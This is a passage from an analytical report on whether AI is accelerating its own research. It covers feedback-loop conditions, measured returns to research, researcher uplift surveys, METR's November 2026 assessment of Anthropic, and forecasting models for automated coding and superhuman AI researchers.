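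The choice of unit still affects whether growth counts as faster than exponential. Ord shows that a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not, though if either reaches infinity at a finite time, so does the other. In this section, acceleration of the loop means an increase in the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, whatever scale is used for capability.

Some scales can also reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. The time horizon would become infinite if a system were perfectly reliable at the kinds of task the measure covers. Effective compute might behave similarly. Ord notes that much recent progress relies on reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, so even unlimited effective compute might leave AI systems weak at work that is hard to grade.

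### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition without assuming that any of the relations is a power law. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of A is higher when A is higher, with outside inputs such as human labour and training compute held fixed. Two paths lead from A back to its own improvement. One is direct, because earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The other runs through capability. Growth accelerates if

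(elasticity of dA/dt to A, directly) + (elasticity of dA/dt to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

In the research equation the direct term is 1 − β and the product is λpq, so this is the same condition as before. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors that researchers could in principle measure separately:

(return to research) × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

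The factors correspond to λ/β, p and q. Each can change as AI improves, so the condition may hold today but fail after another doubling.

The paper avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. In a note for METR, two of its co-authors explain that some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for growth faster than exponential. These claims are very different, because a company could automate all its AI research and still see progress fade. This happens, for example, when pq = 1, λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, which gives a total exponent of 0.9. Overlooking this possibility is the main gap in Good's reasoning, which goes straight from a machine that can design better machines to an explosion.

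Any scarce input can weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, experiment compute, the compute that runs AI researchers, data and training compute. How much a shortage matters depends on whether other inputs can make up for it. If half the time in a research project goes on waiting for experiments, and AI speeds up only the other half, the project can never go more than twice as fast. The gain from each further improvement in AI would then shrink towards zero. The METR note doesn't present the evidence for any one of these limits as overwhelming, so it doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It describes the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

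### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

An AI system can be good at improving algorithms without being equally good at other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which helps with AI research, from broad capability, which raises output in the rest of the economy. Of the two, only narrow capability appears in the condition for A to accelerate.

Broad capability accelerates only under a stricter condition. The total exponent plus the percentage change in the elasticity of broad capability for each one percent rise in A must be above 1. For example, if the total exponent is 1.2 but that elasticity falls by 0.3 percent for each one percent rise in A, the sum is 0.9, so the growth of broad capability slows down while algorithms improve ever faster.

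This could happen if scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but other work needs data that nobody has collected. In practice, AI might improve fastest at tasks that are easy to check. Software and much of mathematics would then advance quickly along with AI research, while fields where results are harder to check lagged behind. Narrow progress could also spread to other fields. For instance, a system built to score well on research benchmarks might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

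Acceleration can also stop within AI research itself, if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training involves two processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and AI can improve only A₂. If both start at 2, then A = 1.

| Improvement in A₂ | Overall efficiency A | Gain from the latest tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | – |
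| 10 times | 1.82 | 82% |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 2.00 | 1% |

The first tenfold improvement almost doubles overall efficiency. After that, nearly all the cost is in the process that AI can't improve, so further gains in the other process add very little. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. Progress would resume only if AI learned to improve both processes.

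A low ceiling on improvement has the same effect. If the low-level programs that run on AI chips achieve half of the highest possible efficiency, perfecting them can at most double it. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. The paper suggests that AI will help most where results take few resources to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where a proper test takes many.

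A series of spurts could still look like sustained acceleration if each began before the last ended. As with successive S-curves in the time horizon, the data from one spurt don't show whether another will follow. Records of which research tasks AI is speeding up would be more informative than the overall growth rate, because they would show whether the remaining bottlenecks are moving.

### Loops through revenue and compute

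So far we have assumed a fixed amount of compute, but better AI earns money, which companies spend on more compute to build better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with technological loops between fields of research. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

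World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that economic growth is explosive if every dollar the economy spends on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. AI makes this possible by letting machines replace labour. Factories have always produced goods that paid for more factories, but they couldn't produce more workers.

The technological part works because advances in one field help others. Suppose there are two fields, such as training algorithms and methods for running finished models cheaply. A one percent gain in either field speeds up its own progress by 0.8 percent and the other's by 0.3 percent. If only one field improved, its progress would slow over time, since 0.8 is below 1. But when both improve by one percent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, so together they accelerate. An estimate for a single field can therefore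 miss an acceleration that depends on several.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same framework to AI companies. Let y be the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability, d the elasticity of capability with respect to data, and e the elasticity of algorithmic improvement with respect to the compute used for research. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency affect capability equally, their condition becomes

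S + y·(q + d) + y·q·e/β > 1

S is the strength of the original loop. The second term covers revenue spent on training compute and data, and the third covers revenue spent on research compute. With invented values of S = 0.6, y = 0.5, q = 0.4, d = 0.1, e = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the three terms are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.20. Their sum is 1.05, so growth accelerates even though the research loop alone is well below the threshold.

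The second term represents the chips and data that AI's earnings buy. If AI earned enough, these purchases could drive an acceleration without better algorithms or any contribution from AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues count this as self-sustaining too, because compute that AI's own earnings pay for is no longer an outside input. This kind of acceleration would look different in the data from one driven by better algorithms, because the growth of compute would also speed up.

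Economic loops are also likely to be slower than loops through software, since companies have to build chip factories, data centres and power plants. The formula assumes that compute and data accumulate in step with revenue. This is a reasonable approximation for one company, which can buy more chips without much effect on their price. It is much less reasonable for the whole industry, because prices rise when every company buys more at once, and part of the extra revenue goes to paying those higher prices.

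In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Speed matters because the remaining tasks are the hardest for AI, and a delay in automating them would allow diminishing returns to slow growth.

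## Measurements of how strong the feedback is

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration has three factors. Rough estimates exist for two of them, the return to research and how much capability responds to better algorithms. The evidence on the third, how much research effort responds to capability, is mostly surveys and counts of computer code, plus a study of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026.

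### The return to research

If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of effort by averaging the growth rates of its inputs: staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. They weight each input by how much companies spend on it, which assumes that companies divide their spending in the most productive way.

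Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The table combines growth in effort with several estimates of algorithmic progress. Growth rates are logarithmic, so if effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a year, the return is 1.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Return if effort doubles each year | Return if effort triples each year |
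|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

In the simplest loop, which only adds more AI researchers, progress accelerates whenever the return is above 1. Most of the returns in the table are above 1, but the case that Cunningham and colleagues choose, in which both triple, gives a return of exactly 1. The method also understates the return while progress is speeding up, because efficiency hasn't yet caught up with the extra effort.

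Two earlier studies, *Estimating Idea Production* by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and a 2025 report for Forethought by Eth and Davidson, used the history of software. Cunningham and colleagues cite both as evidence that ideas get harder to find in software too, so human researchers alone can't produce a self-sustaining acceleration. That leaves open whether AI researchers could. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, read the 2024 study as showing that a return above 1 is possible, but call the evidence imperfect and mixed.

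### Can extra researchers make up for scarce experiments?

AI systems can add labour by thinking and coding, but testing ideas still takes compute. Whitfill and Wu study how well labour can replace the compute used for experiments. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies raise compute per worker when wages rise one percent relative to the price of compute.

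Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, and the stock of chips is fixed. In the notation of the research equation, where λ measures how well researchers work in parallel and β how quickly ideas get harder to find, explosive growth requires

- λ > β if σ is above 1, so that labour can replace experiments
- s·λ > β if σ is exactly 1, where s is labour's share of research input
- β < 0 if σ is below 1, so that experiments are a hard limit.

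With a return λ/β of 1.5 and a labour share of one half, the first condition holds but the second does not. The third would hold only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The estimates of σ come from 27 yearly observations of the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If raw compute is the input that matters, σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and compute can easily replace each other.

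Their second version counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero. A σ of zero would mean that more labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

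The data aren't good enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, whose effect the second version is supposed to measure. Epoch AI has since estimated a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 percent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, though the definitions may differ. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu inferred many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

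The key question in this disagreement is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. If AI systems became better than people at extrapolating from small experiments, the limit would loosen. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive way to learn more, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

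In *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026), METR measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, as they spent more money. The gains levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. Cunningham and colleagues list such rapidly diminishing returns among the best evidence against acceleration. The result shows why a burst of quick improvements may not last, but it comes from one small, well-defined task and may not hold across a whole research programme, where a team that exhausts one problem can move to another.

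### How much AI multiplies a researcher's output

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a researcher's useful output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it precisely. An uplift of 4 means that a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking.

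The oldest and best-controlled measurement comes from a trial METR ran in early 2025, which randomly allowed or forbade AI on experienced open-source developers' tasks. AI made tasks take 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent (METR, 2026), though the developers thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

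Surveys give larger estimates. Technical workers in a METR survey in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported gains of about 4 times in March 2026, according to the document released with Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research considers a true uplift of 4 times very unlikely. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave the company's staff survey little weight because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at judging their own speed-up.

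Code output offers a less subjective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what it might mean for research as a whole. Suppose researchers used to spend a share s of their time coding, AI helps with nothing else, and the two kinds of work combine so that

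uplift = (increase in code output)^s

With s = 0.5, the uplift is √8 ≈ 2.8. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in coding output implies a speed-up of perhaps 23-fold per hour of coding, and a lot of time freed for other work. If they are easy to substitute, researchers will have moved time towards coding, and the speed-up per hour was only about fivefold.

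Other corrections change Kwa's estimate more. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes almost twice as many lines of code for the same job, as limited data from METR's trial suggest, it falls to about 2. Kwa's central figure is 2.5, and he notes that some colleagues disagree.

An uplift of 2.5 speeds up research by a factor of less than 2.5, because experiments still take compute. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed of research grows as uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 makes it twice as fast.

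### The September 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues put the available numbers into the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and asked how large the missing one would have to be. They set the return to research at 1. From a regression on Epoch AI's data, they took the response of capability to better algorithms to be 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each natural-log unit of effective compute. The threshold is then

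1/(1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Acceleration would sustain itself if each additional ECI point raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive to meet that threshold.

At the threshold, AI could keep progress going at the old rate even if companies stopped adding people and chips. At threefold growth a year, better algorithms add 6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7 points to the index. If each point adds 15 percent to research effort, seven points roughly triple it, which is as much as new staff and chips have been adding each year.

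To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They took the uplift to be about 1 for the earlier model and accepted the surveyed value of 4 for the later one. Since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, each point raised the uplift by about 9 percent. The loop is therefore a little over half as strong as it needs to be, and they conclude that current feedback is probably not self-sustaining, though it appears to be strengthening.

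Several inputs could change that conclusion:

- The fourfold uplift is a self-report and probably too high. Kwa's 2.5 would give 6 percent per point.
- Uplift measures the effect on people, while the condition needs the effect on all research effort, including experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent for labour, a fourfold uplift raises effort only 2.1-fold, or 5 percent per point.
- An average over 16 points hides any recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the latest points may be worth more than the first.
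- The threefold growth of algorithms is an estimate for pre-training up to 2023. If the true figure is tenfold and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the 9 percent observed.
- The slope of 6.5 assumes that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable, which the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues contradict for at least some advances.

However, changing one input at a time exaggerates the uncertainty, because the inputs together have to match the actual rise in the index. At 6.5 points per log unit, threefold growth in algorithms and fivefold growth in training compute would add almost 18 points a year, but the index has risen by 14. The table keeps the rise fixed at 14 points a year, with compute growing fivefold and research effort threefold.

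| Yearly growth of algorithms | Slope that fits, in points per log unit | Points a year from algorithms | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 6.5 | 3.5 | 31% |
| 3 times | 5.2 | 5.7 | 19% |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 8.2 | 13% |

Faster algorithmic progress implies a lower slope, so the threshold stays above 9 percent even with tenfold growth. It drops to about 8 percent only if research effort has also been merely doubling each year. The conclusion is therefore more robust than its weak inputs suggest, but it still depends on an uplift that nobody has measured well.

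Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second way to estimate the missing number. They model effective AI labour as K·e^(γ·ECI), where K is the compute that runs AI researchers and γ measures how much one index point is worth relative to more compute. Older estimates of the trade-off between training compute and compute per answer imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. The effect of one index point on research effort is then γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Even with a γ of 0.3, that share would have to be at least half for the effect to reach the threshold of 0.15. Companies don't publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. This estimate therefore also suggests an effect below the threshold, though it ignores the possibility that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run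 AI researchers as well as making them more capable.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR reported on whether progress inside Anthropic had sped up. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked with the company's internal data for eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

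The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates of its growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate:

| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores that include models from all developers | 1.4 times |
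| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's index may have scored the company's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, although it thinks other factors probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

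Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers are left with a chart of index scores and METR's judgement, so they can assess the case that progress is faster much more easily than the case that AI is the cause.

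Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

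### Other explanations for the faster growth

A single large improvement can look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit a one-off jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no other change of pace. Adding unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a jump combined with a faster trend also fits. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches the data quite well, though this required guessing which unnamed internal models belonged to the Mythos family.

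A change of slope needn't come from AI doing research either. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reinforcement learning for reasoning took off and coding agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's trend didn't change until late 2025, when it steepened by a similar factor. Anthropic may therefore have had the same speed-up from reinforcement learning, only later, in which case the industry as a whole has not sped up twice.

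This account explains the size of the change and why the result is weaker when METR includes other developers. It is also consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's guess that AI is responsible for most of the speed-up now, but the reasons for that guess are redacted, and the public data aren't enough to tell which is right. If reinforcement learning is the cause, Anthropic's pace should slow once the share of compute used for it stops growing.

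### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

If AI did cause most of the acceleration, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted material, sets out the inference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. If effective compute grows twice as fast but training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth, so they must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, since the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
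2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiment compute. If they matter equally and compute keeps to its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Uplift has to keep rising just to hold the new pace, so after several months it may need to be about 10.

The first step depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms. If the exponential growth rate of the total doubles and that of compute stays the same, the algorithmic growth rate must be multiplied by 2 plus the ratio of compute's rate to the old algorithmic rate. With compute growing fivefold a year, that multiplier is 3.5 if algorithms were improving threefold a year and 2.7 if tenfold. Cotra's 2.5 to 3 therefore requires that algorithms were already improving at least fivefold a year.

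The second step is more sensitive to its assumptions. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires an uplift of 3.5 to 7. If labour's weight is only a third, roughly the share of salaries in one estimate of the cost of developing a model, the required uplift is 8 to 27. If labour is useless without more experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, no uplift is large enough.

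The third step can outweigh the other two. The table uses the research equation with λ = 1, equal weights for labour and experiments, and a prior rate of algorithmic improvement of threefold a year.

| Speed of algorithmic progress, relative to before | Uplift needed at first | After six months, return to research of 1 | After six months, return of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 times | 9 | 81 | 27 |

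A tenfold uplift in research labour is reasonable if algorithms are improving about twice as fast as before. If they are improving three times as fast, the same reasoning implies a 27- to 81-fold uplift, far more than anyone reports. In that case, something other than research labour, such as gains from reinforcement learning, must have caused part of the acceleration.

Cotra finds support for her figure in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who now put their uplift at about 12, but METR has warned against this kind of evidence. The inference also assumes that AI caused the speed-up, so a plausible result can't confirm that it did. Her figure is best read as what follows if METR's conclusion is right, not as a separate measurement.

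### Faster progress below the threshold

The September calibration found that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself. Two months later, METR found that progress at Anthropic was twice as fast as it had been in the past. The two results are compatible because METR measured progress while the company's inputs were still growing, whereas the calibration estimates what would happen if human labour and training compute stopped growing.

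Under this calibration, a weak feedback loop can double the growth rate of effective compute. Suppose that each year, people and chips still triple research effort, training compute still grows fivefold, and algorithms would improve threefold without AI's help. If each index point adds 9 percent to research effort, growth in effective compute settles at about 2.3 times its old rate. If each point adds 5 percent, it settles at 1.4 times. Growth stops accelerating after that in both cases, and it would fade if the outside inputs stopped growing.

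Even with Cotra's tenfold uplift, the feedback is below the threshold. METR's chart shows Anthropic's index, the AECI, rising 29 points a year. If the whole tenfold gain came in that one year, each point added about 8 percent to researchers' output, and only 4 percent to total research effort if experiments count for half. This calculation assumes that AECI and ECI points are equal, which is plausible because Anthropic's earlier rate of about 15 AECI points a year is close to the whole industry's 14 ECI points. Staff reports also show no sharp rise in the effect per point. The uplift they reported went from fourfold in March to twelvefold in the autumn, while the index rose by perhaps 17 points, so uplift grew by between 6 and 7 percent per point.

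METR's result is still evidence that the loop is stronger than many people expected. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he now thinks rising capability adds much more research labour than he had believed. He also argues that progress could not have doubled if experiment compute were already a strict limit, because only the growth of labour had accelerated. If AI caused the speed-up, this rules out the most extreme version of Whitfill and Wu's second result, though a limit could still appear later, or algorithms could stall without larger training runs. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has to conclude that the same research effort now yields more progress, which would also strengthen the loop.

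Davidson considers the evidence far from overwhelming and thinks a self-sustaining acceleration may or may not happen. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster. A single change of slope is consistent with both outcomes. In a self-sustaining loop, the slope would keep rising while staff and compute grew at the same rate as before, and one year of data since the break is too little to show whether the slope is still rising.

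## Forecasting models that combine the parts

Forecasters who want to estimate the date of a milestone simulate the whole chain, from compute to capability to research and back, because a change in the pace of progress doesn't give a date by itself. They guess the values that haven't been measured.

### From inputs to a date

A typical simulation moves forward in short steps of time. In each step it

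1. raises training compute along an assumed path
2. multiplies it by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute
3. uses a curve to work out how much research AI can do at that level
4. combines this with human labour and experiment compute to get research effort, which raises algorithmic efficiency through the research equation.

In these models, AI reaches the milestone when effective compute passes a threshold. Forecasters run the simulation many times, drawing each uncertain input from a range, and report the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone.

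Without feedback from AI to research, one division gives the date:

years = log(E\*/E) / log g

E is today's effective compute, E\* is the threshold and g is the yearly growth factor. If g is 10, each tenfold error in the threshold shifts the forecast date by one year. Feedback makes g rise as AI improves.

### Thresholds based on the brain

Nobody can observe E\* in advance. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report (2020) estimated it mainly from the human brain. She asked how much compute it would take to train a system that computes about as much as a brain, if it had to plan seconds, weeks or years ahead. She then took a weighted average of these and other estimates, including one based on the total computation in animal brains over evolution. Her median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was around 2050.

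Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept the brain-based threshold and added feedback. It also introduced a gap between the effective compute needed for AI to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and the effective compute needed to do all of them. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000. A wide gap means AI helps with research for a long time before it takes over the work. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers AI forecasting, Davidson expected AI to go from 20 to 100 percent of jobs in about three years and to become significantly superhuman within another year. With his chosen settings, the model predicted full automation around 2040.

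Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses the same two quantities. If the gap is G orders of magnitude, the share of work tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀)·(1 − log₁₀(E\*/E)/G)

for E between E\*/10^G and E\*. The starting share f₀ is set so that the model matches the world's actual spending on computing. With f₀ = 0.1 and G = 4, AI can do 10 percent of tasks at a ten-thousandth of the threshold, 55 percent at a hundredth and all of them at the threshold.

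*GATE* also simulates the economy. In the model, a planner divides output among consumption, chips, research and other capital. Automation raises output, which pays for more chips. With median settings, the model reaches full automation in 2034. The paper acknowledges that its version of effective compute can't represent methods whose benefit depends on scale, such as the transformer in Gundlach's experiments.

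### A threshold based on measured progress

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) in December 2025. Instead of starting from the brain, it extends METR's time horizon to a length at which the forecasters think AI could do all of a company's coding. The effective compute at that point is the threshold. The simulation has three stages:

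- **Coding.** This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff.
- **Research judgement.** AI gets better at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, which the model calls "research taste". The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, whose judgement matches that of the best human researcher and which makes human researchers unnecessary.
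- **Self-improvement.** AI systems carry on the research alone. They become at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then far better.

In the last stage, better coding adds less and less because compute limits the number of experiments, so a fast acceleration usually has to come from better judgement about which experiments to run. The model therefore includes a test of whether each doubling of research speed would take less time than the last if judgement improved while compute and coding ability stayed fixed. The result depends on three quantities: how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than the median researcher's, how quickly AI's judgement improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

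This is the loop condition again, with judgement as the only link. Suppose research effort grows as A^j through better judgement, where A is algorithmic efficiency, and λ = 1 in the research equation. The loop strength is then S = j/β, and each doubling of research speed takes

b = 2^(1/S − 1)

times as long as the one before. In the model's median case b is 1.2, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.8, so judgement alone is not enough. But b is below 1 in 38 percent of the simulations, and below 0.7, a loop strength of about 2, in 17 percent. Compute keeps growing in the simulations, so AI can still become superhuman when the condition fails. The time from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence ranges from months to much longer, when progress fizzles out until more compute arrives.

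### The assumptions that move the dates most

The forecast date depends heavily on the shape of the time-horizon trend. With forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the Automated Coder arrives in 2029 if horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and in 2034 if they grow exponentially. If the exponential trend also uses the recent doubling time of about four months, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030.

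The forecasts also depend on how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. At median settings, the group's previous model put a similar milestone in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimate of this early speed-up. Slower growth in compute and staff, the inclusion of experiment compute, and revised estimates of other quantities each added about a year. The old model implicitly assumed that AI that doubled the speed of research would double the rate of progress forever, ignoring that ideas get harder to find. It also had a programming error that exaggerated the early speed-up.

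### Four forecasts in a year

The table gives median dates from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, who adjust the model's results using their own judgement. The first three rows are for the Automated Coder, and the last is for the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | new model |
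| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | coding uplift and revenue added |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to METR's revised task set and added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Over ten doublings, Kokotajlo's change brings the forecast forward by 15 months. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that brings the forecast forward by about six more months.

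The required horizon was a weak point, since nobody knows what length corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus one. If u is today's uplift, u\* the uplift of an Automated Coder and d the doubling time, the wait is

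d × log₂((u\* − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates are u = 2, u\* = 20 and d = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| none | May 2028 |
| uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
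| an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Of the method's inputs, the required uplift affects the forecast least, which is the method's main advantage over the time horizon. But the other inputs come largely from surveys. Anthropic's staff reported that coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers. The calculation is also sensitive to small survey errors when uplift is close to 1. If the first survey had given 1.1 instead of 1.25, the implied doubling time would have been 1.4 months.

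The August update also extrapolates AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave similar dates, but he chose the key inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The forecasters still disagreed widely about how late the Automated Coder might arrive. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

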